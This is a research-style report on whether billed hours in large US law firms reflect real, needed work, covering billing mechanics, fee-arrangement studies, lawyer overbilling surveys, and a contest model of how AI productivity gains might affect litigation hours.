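# Do lawyers' billed hours reflect real work? Inefficiency in large-firm litigation and estimates of what AI could save

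## How large-firm litigation is staffed and billed

Under hourly billing, a law firm charges its client for the time its lawyers record, at a set rate for each lawyer. Large US firms handle most of their litigation this way, so the invoice is the usual record of how much labour a lawsuit took. Clients and courts use invoices to judge whether a fee was fair, and others use lawyers' time records to estimate how much legal work there is and, more recently, how much of it artificial intelligence (AI) could do. The records suit these purposes only to the extent that the hours reflect work that was done and that the client needed, and lawyers have argued for decades about how closely the hours meet that standard.

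A firm's partners own it and share its profits. Its associates are salaried lawyers, mostly in their first decade of practice, and it may also hire contract lawyers for a single project, often to read documents. Much of the partners' income comes from the gap between what an associate earns and what the client pays for the associate's time. *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* (Henderson, 2026) reported salaries at major firms of $235,000 for first-year associates and up to $455,000 for senior ones. Over 1,950 billable hours, a typical annual target, that comes to between $121 and $233 an hour. Davis Polk, a large New York firm, billed second-year associates at $1,410 an hour in the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy, according to *RAISES!!!* (2026) on the legal news site Above the Law. The difference is not all profit, because it also has to cover bonuses, offices,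 support staff and time the firm never collects on, but it is why partners care about leverage, the number of associates per partner.

### One lawsuit, from complaint to judgment

Suppose a manufacturer sues a supplier over faulty parts, and the supplier hires a large firm to defend it. A partner meets the supplier's in-house lawyer, assesses how serious the claim looks and chooses a strategy. A senior associate interviews the engineers while a junior associate researches the law. The firm then answers the complaint or files a motion asking the judge to dismiss it. The junior associate typically drafts such a motion, the senior associate rewrites it and the partner edits the result, so three people bill time to one document.

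The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence the other requests. The lawyers exchange written questions and demands for documents, and argue about how much each demand covers. If the supplier holds half a million emails, contract lawyers may do the first round of document review, reading and sorting them. Associates check the doubtful ones, especially for privilege, the right to withhold confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. Witnesses then give depositions, answering questions under oath before trial. A junior associate spends days assembling the exhibits for a deposition, and a partner or senior associate asks the questions.

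When discovery ends, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that the important facts are not in dispute. The parties can settle at any point, and few cases reach trial. If the case does go to trial, the whole team works evenings and weekends, though only some of them appear in court. An appeal may follow.

Corporate clients often require lawyers to code each time entry by the part of the case it belongs to. The usual scheme is the Uniform Task-Based Management System (UTBMS), whose litigation phases, according to its *Litigation Code Set Code Definitions* (2023), are L100 (case assessment), L200 (pleadings and motions), L300 (discovery), L400 (trial) and L500 (appeal). The finer codes depend on the purpose of the work. A lawyer should code time spent reading an email as L110 (fact investigation) if the aim is to learn the facts, L320 (document production)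 if it is to decide whether to hand the email over, and L330 if it is to prepare for a witness. A separate set for electronic discovery, which EDRM's *UTBMS eDiscovery Code Set* dates to 2011, adds another code for document review, L650. Very few clients ask for the activity codes that would show whether the lawyer was writing or talking, according to Thomson Reuters' *About UTBMS codes*. A coded invoice therefore shows fairly well which part of the case an hour belongs to, but it is poorer at showing what the lawyer did, and no code marks whether the client needed the hour.

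### The life of a time entry

Most lawyers record time in tenths of an hour. The junior associate might enter 0.4 hours under L320 with the description "review engineers' emails for privilege". Ideally lawyers record their time as they work, but Woolley's *Time for Change* (2004) concluded from the American literature that many reconstruct it at the end of the day, the week or even the month. Lawyers working from memory could record too much time or too little. Woolley thinks they are more likely to record too much where firms judge them by their hours, though this is an argument from incentives, not a measurement.

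Rounding adds a smaller error, which always overstates the time worked. A lawyer who spends three minutes on an email for each of two clients has worked six minutes but may bill twelve. The North Carolina State Bar allows this if both clients agreed to six-minute units and the total is not clearly excessive. Larger units overstate time more. With a quarter-hour minimum, four two-minute phone calls are billed as an hour. Woolley estimated that perhaps 25% of American lawyers used quarter-hour units, but that figure is more than twenty years old.

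The firm then gathers the entries into a draft invoice, the pre-bill. PointOne's *Optimizing Pre-Bill and Proforma Review for Law Firms*, a software vendor's guide, describes two rounds of review. A senior associate or someone on the billing staff first checks for vague descriptions and entries that break the client's rules, and the partner in charge of the client then decides what to charge. Mark Herrmann, a former partner at a large firm, called this review "torture" and had his teenage son help with it, according to ABA Journal's *Onetime BigLaw Partner, Now In-House, Was Aided by Teen Son*.

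Partners cut many hours when they edit draft bills. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Billing Efficiency and Write Downs* (2023) surveyed 245 people at firms with 11 or more lawyers, so its results are not limited to the largest firms. About 43% of partners said they always or usually trim a bill because the work took longer than they expected, and only 14% because they feared the client would object. When partners cut the time of lawyers they supervise, the most common reasons are that a junior associate was still learning, that someone took too long over a task, and that the time went to online legal research. Clients would often have resented these hours. But 46% of partners said they simply take off a dollar amount "to make the client bill work", which can lower the price without changing the hours on the invoice. Lawyers also choose not to record some of their time, which the Institute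 calls silent write-downs.

The client can then cut the bill further. Most corporate and insurance clients have billing guidelines that a firm must follow to get paid, and many send invoices to outside reviewers who strike entries that break the guidelines, according to Above the Law's *AI and Billing* (2026). The client pays what is left, perhaps after negotiating. By then the lawyer, the partner and the client's reviewer may each have removed hours that somebody worked, and the final invoice seldom shows why.

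### Why firms came to bill by the hour

Before the Second World War, few lawyers tracked their time. Companies paid a monthly or yearly retainer, or a set price per task, often from the local bar association's price list. Injured individuals commonly paid a contingent fee, a share of their winnings. Shepherd and Cloud, in *Time and Money* (1999), trace the rise of hourly billing to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure of 1938, which opened up pretrial discovery in the federal courts. By the mid-1970s, thirty-two states had similar rules. Lawyers could no longer predict what a case would cost, since much of the cost depended on how many discovery demands the opponent made. Two surveys from 1951 found no discovery in more than half of cases and voluminous discovery in some.

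One economic model of legal fees weighs two costs, risk and moral hazard. Under a fixed fee, the lawyer bears the loss when a case takes more work than expected, which is harder for a small firm than for a large corporate client. Moral hazard arises because a fixed fee tempts the lawyer to do too little work, while an hourly fee tempts the lawyer to do too much. The best arrangement for client and lawyer together is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs. That was the fixed fee while the cost of a case was predictable. When it became unpredictable, lawyers wanted a premium for quoting a fixed price, and billing guides of the 1960s suggested about 25%. A company that expected to lose less than that to padding and overwork was better off paying by the hour.

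The history fits this explanation reasonably well. Companies' in-house lawyers in Atlanta insisted on hourly rates in the 1960s, to the displeasure of many firms, and by 1978 hourly billing covered most private legal work outside contingent-fee cases. But there were other reasons for the change. Bar associations were promoting time records as a way to raise lawyers' incomes, which had fallen well behind doctors', and corporate managers liked a unit they could count. The switch also began nearly two decades after the new rules, a lag that Shepherd and Cloud attribute to slow adoption by the states, the time lawyers took to learn, and inertia. If they are right, clients accepted some excess hours from the start because the alternative would have cost them more. Shepherd and Cloud also suspected that much larger firms, better able to absorb losses on a bad case, might return to fixed fees. That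 has mostly not happened. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 94% of partners named hourly billing as their main method.

### Hour targets and the rules on fees

Associates do not share the firm's profits, so firms tie their bonuses to hours. The average requirement in 2015–16 was 1,892 billable hours a year, and 1,930 at firms with more than 700 lawyers, according to *Update on Associate Hours Worked* by NALP, an association for legal careers and recruitment. King & Spalding, a large firm, expects 2,400 "productive" hours a year, of which at least 1,950 must be billable for an associate to qualify for the annual bonus, according to Bloomberg Government's *King & Spalding Wants Associates to Log 2,400 'Productive' Hours* (2025). Over 48 working weeks, that is 50 hours a week, about 41 of them billable. In a Bloomberg Law survey, 92% of respondents said the consequence of missing the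 target was a lower bonus or none, according to Above the Law's *How Many Hours Is Your Soul Worth* (2026). Associates who are slightly short of the target near the end of the year therefore have a strong incentive to bill more hours.

The main ethical limit on lawyers' fees is Rule 1.5 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules, which binds lawyers once a state adopts a version of it. The text in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.5 Fees* (2022) is typical. It bars unreasonable fees and lists eight factors for judging whether a fee is reasonable. The list begins with time and labour, but also includes the customary local fee, the sum at stake and the result. A bill could therefore include many hours the client did not need and still pass as reasonable if other firms charge similar fees. An official comment on the rule adds that lawyers paid by the hour should not exploit the arrangement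 through "wasteful procedures".

In Formal Opinion 93-379 (December 1993), the ABA's ethics committee wrote that a lawyer who spends four hours on work for three clients has not earned twelve billable hours. A lawyer who flies six hours for one client and works five of them for another may not bill eleven, and a lawyer may not charge again for old work reused for a second client. The committee did let lawyers round up to a minimum period such as a tenth or a quarter of an hour, in a sentence that the legal software company Clio quotes. The Alabama State Bar adopted the whole opinion as its own rule in *Guidelines for billing by lawyers for professional fees, disbursements, and other expenses* (1994). The State Bar of California is less strict and permits full charges to two clients for the same time if the lawyer discloses it, the clients consent and the fee is not unconscionable.

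The committee also condemned overstaffing a project to generate hours, which is much harder to police. In an opinion on emails within a firm, the North Carolina State Bar distinguished "time padding", billing for time nobody spent, from "task padding", billing for tasks the client did not need, and ruled both dishonest. The case before it involved a $200-an-hour lawyer who billed for writing an email to his $75-an-hour paralegal. The paralegal billed for reading and answering it, and the lawyer then billed for reading the answer. The bar said that whether this was padding depended, case by case, on whether the exchange helped the client.

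### Sorting the hours on an invoice

Whether billed hours reflect real work is more than one question. An hour may be unworked, meaning that nobody worked on the matter during it, because the lawyer invented it, rounded up or charged two clients for the same time. It may be worked but unnecessary, meaning that a fully informed client would not have paid for it. "Fully informed" is best read as knowing everything the lawyer could have known at the time, so sensible research that led nowhere still counts as necessary. A necessary hour may also be offsetting, meaning that it mainly cancels the other side's efforts, so both sides could drop such hours without changing the likely result.

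Suppose the supplier's firm bills 100 hours for one month of discovery. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Type of hour | Hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unworked | 4 | Sixty short entries each gained three minutes by rounding (3 hours); the partner billed an hour of a flight that he spent on another client's brief (1 hour) |
| Unnecessary | 16 | A second associate sat silent through a seven-hour deposition; a junior associate spent nine hours researching a point that a colleague had already settled |
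| Needed, not offsetting | 50 | The team interviewed engineers, found the inspection records and questioned the main witness |
| Needed, offsetting | 30 | The team fought the manufacturer's demands for more documents and drafted equally broad demands in return |
| Total billed | 100 | |
| Written off, not on the invoice | 10 | The partner cut six hours of a junior associate's slow work; the senior associate never entered four hours of useful evening calls |

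The firm's lawyers worked 106 hours on the case that month, counting 96 of the 100 hours billed and 10 hours that were written off. The client needed 84 of those hours, made up of 80 on the invoice and four hours of unbilled calls. The invoice overstates the needed work by 16 hours and understates the hours worked by six. Its total looks more accurate than it is because the errors partly cancel.

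Woolley remarks that a client has little reason to care whether it paid for useless work or for work that never took place. The difference is large for anyone counting jobs, because unworked hours employ nobody, while the silent associate at the deposition was paid to be there. Some types of hours are also easier to detect than others. Anyone who compares the two bills can see that a flight was charged to two clients, and a reviewer who knows the file may notice duplicated research. Offsetting hours look like good work on either side's invoice. To identify them, someone would have to see both sides and guess how the case would have gone if each had done less.

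## Whether hourly pay lengthens cases: theory and comparisons of fee arrangements

Hourly pay may produce unnecessary hours, because the lawyer who decides how much work a case needs also earns more by doing more work. Offsetting hours come from the contest between the two sides, so even a lawyer who cared only about the client would work them. The theory of both is fairly well developed, but the evidence is older and more limited, and most of it comes from cases much smaller than those that large firms handle.

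### Why an hourly lawyer might do too much

The usual benchmark for necessary work is an imaginary "alter ego" lawyer who cares only about the client's interest. *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, 1985) takes this idea from the legal scholar Earl Johnson. If an hour costs the client $1,000, this lawyer works it only if it improves the client's expected result by more than $1,000. A fully informed client would apply the same test, so any hour that fails it is unnecessary.

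Real clients cannot apply the test, because they hire a lawyer partly for not knowing what the case needs. The lawyer therefore both prescribes the work and sells it. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) classes legal services as credence goods, meaning that buyers struggle to judge their quality even afterwards. If the supplier in the faulty-parts case wins, its managers will not know whether the ninth deposition won it or the claim was always weak. Meanwhile, each extra hour an associate bills is almost all profit to the firm, since the associate's salary is the same whether they bill 40 hours a week or 50.

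Lawyers have less incentive to add unnecessary hours when they are busy. If a lawyer already has more paying work than time, an unnecessary hour for one client displaces a needed hour for another, and the firm gains nothing. The theory therefore predicts excess hours mainly in slack periods, or among associates who are short of their annual target. Gray, Rickman and Fenn (1999) looked for this behaviour in English legal aid (publicly funded legal help). In *Professional Autonomy and the Cost of Legal Aid*, they related legal aid spending in each area to changes in demand for conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling houses. They thought their results might help explain the rising legal aid bill, though total spending cannot show which hours clients did not need.

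A contingent fee instead gives lawyers a reason to end cases sooner. Kritzer and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who works for a third of the winnings and can settle a claim for $6,000 after 20 hours. Settling pays the lawyer $2,000, or $100 an hour. A trial would double the winnings but take another 40 hours, so the lawyer would earn another $2,000 at $50 an hour. The client would take home $4,000 more by going to trial, but a lawyer with other cases waiting would prefer to settle. If the lawyer instead charged $200 an hour, the trial would cost the client $8,000 and add only $6,000. The client should then settle, but the lawyer would earn more by going to trial.

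The theory therefore predicts that hourly lawyers spend longer on the same case than contingent-fee lawyers. Even if that is true, the hourly lawyers are not necessarily doing too much work. The contingent-fee lawyers might be doing too little, or both groups might be doing the wrong amount.

### Long hours as a test for partnership

Firms may also want long hours for reasons unrelated to the client. In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue that because partners share the firm's income, each partner gains when colleagues work hard and loses when the firm promotes someone who will coast. Partners cannot observe how willing an associate is to work hard, so they go by billable hours. Associates know this, and those who would prefer a shorter week work a long one to appear more willing. No single firm can easily relax the standard, because shorter weeks would attract the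 people it least wants as partners. Associates therefore work more hours than is efficient, and Landers and colleagues found support for this in data from two large law firms. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* proposes instead that heavy workloads help a firm find out sooner which associates have the ability to become partners.

Both explanations are about hours per associate, not hours per case. Suppose ten associates each work 2,400 hours a year on tasks that clients need. If they worked 1,800 hours each, the same cases would still take 24,000 hours, and the firm would need 13 or 14 associates. Long hours include unnecessary work only when associates run short of needed work and stretch tasks to keep up their totals. The argument in *Rat Race Redux* implies that associates have a motive to do that, but the study did not measure whether clients ended up with longer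 cases.

### What restrains the hours

Large corporate clients have ways to limit unnecessary hours. A company that sends a firm cases every year can send the next one elsewhere. Its in-house lawyers have often worked at such firms and can tell when a research memo took too long. Many companies ask for a budget for each phase of a case, so a partner who exceeds it has to explain why. Concern for reputation also restrains firms, though less than in most trades, because a client who cannot tell whether a case took too many hours has little to tell other companies. If the incentive theory is right, unnecessary hours should be most common among clients who sue once in their lives and pay by the hour, and less common among the main clients of large firms.

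Large firms have kept hourly fees even though they are the best able to absorb the loss on a bad case. Nuno Garoupa and Fernando Gómez-Pomar, in *Cashing by the Hour* (2008), attribute this to a conflict inside the firm. A lawyer in a partnership serves both the client and the firm, and a contingent fee ties the lawyer's interest to the client's but not necessarily to the partnership's. In their model, the firm uses hourly fees to resolve that conflict. It probably helps that partners can also use hours to compare lawyers on different cases, which they can't do with a share of winnings that may take three years to arrive. On this account, a firm may prefer hourly fees even if it never intends to overwork a case.

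### The contest between two sides

The simplest model of a lawsuit leaves the lawyer's incentives out and lets each client choose how much to spend. Two sides fight over a stake V. The plaintiff spends x, the defendant spends y, and the plaintiff's chance of winning is its share of the total, x/(x + y). The plaintiff's expected gain after costs is

V · x/(x + y) − x

An extra dollar of spending raises the first term by V · y/(x + y)², so the plaintiff goes on spending until that equals one dollar. The defendant faces the same problem with x and y exchanged. Since the two sides are alike, they spend the same amount, and setting y = x gives

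V · x/(2x)² = V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4

In this model, each side spends a quarter of the stake. With $10 million at stake, each side spends $2.5 million, which buys 5,000 hours at $500 an hour. The plaintiff wins half the time, as it would if each side had spent $100. All 10,000 hours are needed in the sense that each client is right to pay for its share given what the other side is doing, but the two sides' hours offset each other.

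Suppose AI halves the time each unit of work takes, where a unit is what a lawyer used to do in an hour. Each side was doing 5,000 units. If neither changed its plans, each would work 2,500 hours and spend $1.25 million. But the plaintiff could double its work to 10,000 units for another $1.25 million, raising its chance of winning from a half to two thirds, which is worth $1.67 million. The defendant has the same incentive. The only stable outcome is for each side to do 10,000 units, which takes 5,000 hours, as before. AI has made work cheaper for both sides equally, so a dollar still buys the same share of the total work and neither client has a reason to spend less.

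The result also holds when one side has a better case. If the facts make each dollar of the plaintiff's work count as much as four of the defendant's, each side spends 16% of the stake instead of 25%, and halving the time each unit of work takes still leaves the hours unchanged. If the cases are equally good but only one side has AI, that side's chance of winning rises to two thirds, and each side works about 4,400 hours. Hours also fall if firms raise their rates or charge clients for the software, because the same $2.5 million then buys less of the lawyers' time.

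The result does not hold when the amount of work is limited. Suppose page limits and the judge's discovery orders hold each side to 6,000 units. Each side then works 3,000 hours with AI instead of 5,000. Some work also has a natural limit. Once the supplier's lawyers have properly searched half a million emails, a second search adds little unless the manufacturer can think of more to ask for.

A budget reduces hours only if the client sets it task by task and cuts the allowance as each task gets quicker. A client who allows $1.5 million both before and after AI buys 3,000 hours each time, but gets more work done with AI.

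Early settlement is harder to explain with this model. In the example, the plaintiff can expect to net $2.5 million by litigating and the defendant can expect to lose $7.5 million, so any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. If they agreed on the first day, nobody would work the 10,000 hours. In practice, most cases settle after substantial work, and the model cannot predict how much. AI might help the two sides see sooner how the case is likely to go, or it might give them more to argue about.

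### Discovery as a precedent

Curl and colleagues make a similar argument in words. They distinguish outputs, such as briefs and motions, from outcomes, such as a good settlement. Outcomes depend on doing better than the opponent, so if AI helps both sides produce more, each needs more output to get the same result. They add that a side may gain by raising the other's costs, since the party with higher costs tends to accept worse terms.

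Curl and colleagues use discovery as their historical example. One party decides how many documents to demand, but the other pays to find and review them. The producing party can retaliate by hiding useful documents among irrelevant ones. Computers made documents much easier to search but also multiplied their number, and Curl and colleagues argue that lawyers exploited this growth to drive up their opponents' costs. They cite estimates that discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it, and that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, the average litigation costs of Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

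They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, and the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The increase from $66 million to $115 million is 74%, but only about 40% after adjusting for general inflation of about 25% over those years. Because the average is per company, it could reflect more lawsuits or higher hourly rates instead of longer cases. Rising rates also push more cases over the $250,000 threshold. The thousand-page estimate comes from a trade association of civil defence lawyers, who have an interest in narrower discovery. A page can also be useful in a case without becoming a trial exhibit.

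*Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging, 2010) used a survey of federal cases that ended in late 2008 to estimate how each feature of a case related to its cost, holding the other features constant. Lee and Willging did the study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Plaintiffs who requested electronic documents had costs about 37% higher than plaintiffs in cases without electronic discovery. Defendants who both requested and produced such documents had costs about 17% higher, and each dispute over electronic documents was associated with a further 10% for either side.

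That fits the arms-race story, but defendants who only produced electronic documents did not have significantly higher costs, even though excessive demands should hurt them most. Selection is also a problem, since parties ask for electronic documents in cases where documents matter, and those cases might have been expensive anyway. Above all, the survey compared cases with and without electronic discovery, not electronic discovery with the paper discovery it replaced. Digitization clearly did not make discovery cheap, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the potential saving went into extra work.

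Curl and colleagues see other limits on the arms race. Courts cap the length of many filings, some legal questions are only so complicated, and judges need time to read what lawyers submit. But limits can loosen. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge may allow broader demands once each document costs less to review. The contest model also leaves out changes in the number of lawsuits. Curl and colleagues cite a very rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase litigation two- to fivefold. In that case, lawyers' total hours could rise even if each case took fewer.

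### Comparing hourly and contingent-fee lawyers

The Civil Litigation Research Project, funded by the US Department of Justice, made one of the few direct comparisons of lawyers' hours under different fee arrangements. It sampled 1,649 lawsuits that had ended in 1978 in federal and state courts in five federal judicial districts, leaving out claims under $1,000 and a few very large cases. In 1981 the researchers interviewed over 1,300 of the lawyers for about an hour each and asked how long they had spent on the case. The lawyers could consult their files, but some relied on memory.

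*Civil Litigation Research Project* (Trubek, Grossman and colleagues, 1983) reported the first results, which did not support the theory. The median hourly lawyer spent 37 hours on a case, and the median lawyer on another arrangement, nearly always a contingent fee, spent 35.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contingent-fee lawyers spent slightly more time on each procedural step, 2.38 hours against 2.00, but that difference was not significant either.

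Two years later, Kritzer and colleagues, most of them from the same team, did find a difference, but only in small cases. They compared 371 hourly lawyers with 267 contingent-fee lawyers, estimating how long each kind would spend on an otherwise identical case. Their model had 30 variables, including the stakes, the complexity of the case and the number of motions the other side filed.

| Type of case | Predicted hours, hourly lawyer | Predicted hours, contingent-fee lawyer |
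|---|---|---|
| Average case of an hourly lawyer | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Average case of a contingent-fee lawyer | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all cases | 49.5 | 45.7 |

Contingent-fee lawyers spent significantly less time than hourly lawyers on cases worth $6,000 or less, which is roughly $30,000 in today's money. The gap was about seven hours, or nearly 22% of the time an hourly lawyer would spend on a $6,000 case. Above $6,000 the gap was no longer significant, and in the largest cases the estimates suggested that contingent-fee lawyers worked longer.

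The two findings are compatible. A contingent-fee lawyer's pay depends on the stakes, so the hours rise faster with the stakes than an hourly lawyer's do. Contingent-fee lawyers spend fewer hours than hourly lawyers on small cases and more on large ones, and an average over all cases combines these opposite differences. When Kritzer and colleagues put all the lawyers into one model with a single variable for the fee arrangement, that variable had no significant effect, much as the first report had found. The gap in small cases still matters, because the median state lawsuit was worth only about $4,500. For bigger cases, the finding of no significant difference is weak, because the estimates become less precise as the stakes move away from the average of $11,000 to $14,000.

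The comparison has two other weaknesses. The first is that lawyers and clients chose their fee arrangements, so the two groups differed in other ways. Contingent-fee lawyers almost always represented plaintiffs, usually individuals, and presumably took cases they expected to win. Of the hourly lawyers, 71% represented defendants, and most of their clients were organizations. Statistical controls can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. The second weakness is that there is no good measure of quality. The team found no link between contingent-fee lawyers' hours and their clients' results, but they had not accounted for how hard the other side worked. The seven hours may therefore have been unnecessary work for hourly clients, or useful work that contingent-fee clients did not get.

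The cases were also very different from a large firm's work today. Kritzer and colleagues excluded any case that took more than 500 hours or had more than $250,000 at stake. In the contest model's hypothetical case, each side spends 5,000 hours.

Lee and Willging's federal survey included larger cases. Among 828 plaintiffs' lawyers, about a third of whom charged by the hour, hourly billing was associated with almost 25% higher costs, other things equal. This fits the theory, but the figure measures dollars, not hours, and some of the gap may come from how clients pay instead of how long lawyers work. The survey had no useful comparison for defence lawyers, who do most of the hourly work in litigation, because fewer than 5% of them used any other arrangement. On both sides, clients of firms with more than 500 lawyers had more than double the costs of clients of sole practitioners. Higher rates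 must explain part of that difference, and overstaffing or difficulties that the survey did not record might explain some of the rest.

### Testing the restraints and the contest

Kritzer and colleagues also used the project's interviews to test how well clients restrain their lawyers, scoring how far each client tried to control the case. Hourly lawyers spent about three fewer hours, or 7% of the time on an average case, when the client was one standard deviation more controlling than average. The first report had found no effect of client control on hourly lawyers, so the result depends on how the researchers set up the model.

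Repeat business does not seem to have reduced hours either. About 62% of the hourly lawyers had taken the case as a service to a regular client. Among those on the defense side, lawyers serving a regular client spent 11 more hours than the others, after the usual controls. Perhaps they took better care of a valued client, or perhaps a client who trusts the firm checks the bill less closely.

The interviews support one part of the contest model. Trubek and colleagues found that the opponent's actions affected lawyers' hours more than the stakes did. In the later analysis, each additional brief from the opponent was associated with about nine more hours of work for an hourly lawyer and four for a contingent-fee lawyer. Each additional discovery step by the opponent was associated with nearly three more hours for either type of lawyer.

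Costs rise much less with the stakes than the model implies. If each side spends a quarter of the stake, doubling the stake should double the cost. In Lee and Willging's survey, a 1% increase in the stakes went with a 0.25% increase in costs for both plaintiffs and defendants, so doubling the stakes adds only about 19%. Trubek and colleagues likewise found many high-stakes cases that took few hours, and concluded that the stakes limit how much work lawyers do but don't determine it.

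Lee and Willging's estimate probably understates the effect of higher stakes, because they compared cases of the same length, complexity and amount of discovery, and higher stakes may well increase all three. Lawyers' guesses about the stakes are also imprecise, which tends to weaken any measured link. But the effect would have to be four times larger to match the model. Work on most cases seems to stop well before another dollar of it would no longer pay for itself, probably because the cases settle or the lawyers run out of useful things to do. If so, AI should reduce hours per case by more than the simple contest model suggests, though by less than the time it saves on each task.

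### Paying lawyers by the case

Under a fixed fee, an extra hour earns the lawyer nothing, so we would expect lawyers to work fewer hours than under hourly pay. The best evidence comes from criminal defence, where governments pay private lawyers to represent people who cannot afford one. A government can change how it pays while the lawyers and the kinds of cases stay much the same, which gives far better evidence than comparing clients who chose different arrangements.

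In November 2012, South Carolina stopped paying these lawyers by the hour and began paying a flat $900 a case, about $100 more than the average payment before. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that lawyers then reported 48% fewer hours. Lawyers on a flat fee have little reason to keep careful records, and lawyers on an hourly rate have a reason to exaggerate, so reported hours could fall without any change in the work. Court time is harder to misreport because other people can see it. Lawyers became about a quarter less likely to go to court at all, and those who went spent about 30% less time there. Together, these figures imply that court time fell by roughly half, about as much as total reported hours, so most of the drop in reported hours probably reflects less work.

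The clients were apparently no worse off. Schwall found no significant change in guilty verdicts, in the chance of a conviction on a lesser charge, or in sentence length, which averaged about three months less under the flat fee. Taken at face value, this suggests that much of the work done under hourly pay did not affect the outcome of cases.

North Carolina's experience was different. In 2017 the state moved six counties from hourly pay to flat fees, set from the average hours for each type of case to keep total pay similar. The economist Andrew Lee compared these counties with the others, before and after the change, in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (2021). Under flat fees, lawyers reported 11% fewer hours, closed cases 25% sooner, and were 36% more likely to close a case on the day they first met the client. Defendants were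 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to go to jail or prison, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. The mix of lawyers did not change significantly, so Lee attributes the results mostly to reduced effort.

At least some of the hours lost in North Carolina were needed, and a fairly small reduction was associated with serious harm. The two studies are hard to reconcile. Schwall's outcome data may be too noisy to show a moderate harm, and South Carolina's lawyers may have had more unnecessary hours to cut than North Carolina's. Only six counties in Lee's study used flat fees, so a local change in prosecution could have distorted his estimates, though he found similar results when he tested them against randomly chosen groups of counties.

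Evidence from England is consistent with the effect on hours. Fenn, Gray and Rickman (2007), in *Standard fees for legal aid*, studied a reform that replaced payment for time with standard fees for some of a defence lawyer's tasks. According to Schwall's summary, lawyers spent less time on preparation, advocacy and waiting in court, but the researchers did not look at how the cases ended. The time spent waiting seems unnecessary, but the preparation may have been needed.

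The effects are unlikely to be the same size at large firms. Public defence work pays little, so its lawyers probably have fewer unnecessary hours to cut than a corporate litigation team. The defendant also does not pay the bill and has little control over the lawyer, whereas a company can complain or take its next case elsewhere. A fixed fee is therefore less likely to lead a corporate firm to neglect a case. It is unclear whether the fee would also cut more unnecessary hours at these firms, because nobody knows how many there are.

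Corporate fixed-fee deals would be the most relevant comparison, but the main surveys contain very few of them. Kritzer and colleagues found too few flat-fee cases to analyse, and such cases are usually small, simple matters for individuals or small organizations. Comparing a firm's own fixed-fee and hourly cases would be misleading, because a firm will quote a fixed price most readily for work it can predict, such as a routine employment claim, and bill by the hour for less predictable disputes. The hourly cases would then take longer even if the fee arrangement had no effect on how anyone worked.

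A saving for the client does not show that the lawyers worked less, either. If a company replaces $1 million of hourly bills with a fixed fee of $800,000, the firm may have cut unnecessary hours, cut needed ones, or done the same work for less money. The client sees only the price, and since legal work is a credence good, it may not notice if the quality falls. A company with many similar claims could run a better test by assigning some of them to fixed fees at random. The firm would still record its time on all of them, and outside lawyers who did not know the fee arrangement would judge the work.

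## What lawyers say about their own bills

Researchers who study fee arrangements infer unnecessary hours by comparing one group of lawyers with another. Several researchers have instead asked lawyers directly whether they overstate their time or do work their clients do not need, and a surprising number said yes. The answers show roughly how common these practices are among the lawyers who reply, but not how many hours they add.

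### Ross's three surveys

The best-known figures come from William Ross, a law professor at Samford University. *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?* (Ross, 2007) explains that he surveyed lawyers across the United States in 1991, 1995 and 2007 because most evidence on overbilling was anecdotal. In each survey, most respondents billed mainly by the hour, including 82% in 2007.

The 1991 questionnaire went to 500 lawyers in private practice, and 272 (54%) replied. According to Lerman's *Gross Profits?* (1994), half of them admitted billing two clients for the same time, though only 1.2% said they did so frequently. They were more willing to accuse their colleagues. Only 7.3% thought other lawyers never padded their hours, and 12.3% thought others padded frequently.

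In 2007 Ross contacted 5,000 randomly chosen lawyers, and 251 (5%) replied. The figures below compare their answers with those from the mid-1990s. The figures appeared on the Wall Street Journal's law blog, and Overlawyered's *Bill padding, and lots of it* repeats them.

| Respondents who... | 1995–96 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| had sometimes done unnecessary tasks to raise their hours | 40.3% | 54.6% |
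| knew of specific instances of bill padding | about two thirds | about two thirds |
| had double billed | 23% | 34.7% |
| considered double billing unethical | 64.7% | 51.8% |

The share of lawyers admitting double billing fell by half after 1991 and then rose again. The ABA condemned the practice in December 1993, which may explain part of the fall. But different lawyers answered each time, which could have affected the figures as much as any change in billing behavior.

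The meaning of the 54.6% also depends on how Ross worded the question, and accounts of the wording differ. According to the blog, these lawyers had done unnecessary tasks "just to bump up their billable output". Sequence Inc.'s *Survey Considers Downside of Time-Based Billing* (2007) gives a milder version, that the prospect of billing more time sometimes influenced their work. A lawyer who was short of hours and wrote a full memo when a long email would have been enough could agree with the milder statement without thinking the memo unnecessary.

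With so few replies, non-response matters more than sampling error. About 137 lawyers made the admission. If none of the 4,749 who did not reply had ever done the same, the true share would be under 3%, and if all of them had, it would be almost 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we do not know whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Lawyers angry about overbilling may have been more likely to reply, and those who overbilled most may have been less likely to.

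### What the clients thought

In 1991 Ross also questioned 80 corporate counsel, or in-house lawyers. *The Pressures of Billable Hours* (Parker and Ruschena, 2011) compares their answers with those of outside lawyers. About 7% of each group thought hourly billing encouraged fraud "substantially" or "very substantially". Another 27.4% of outside lawyers and 37.5% of corporate counsel thought it had a moderate effect.

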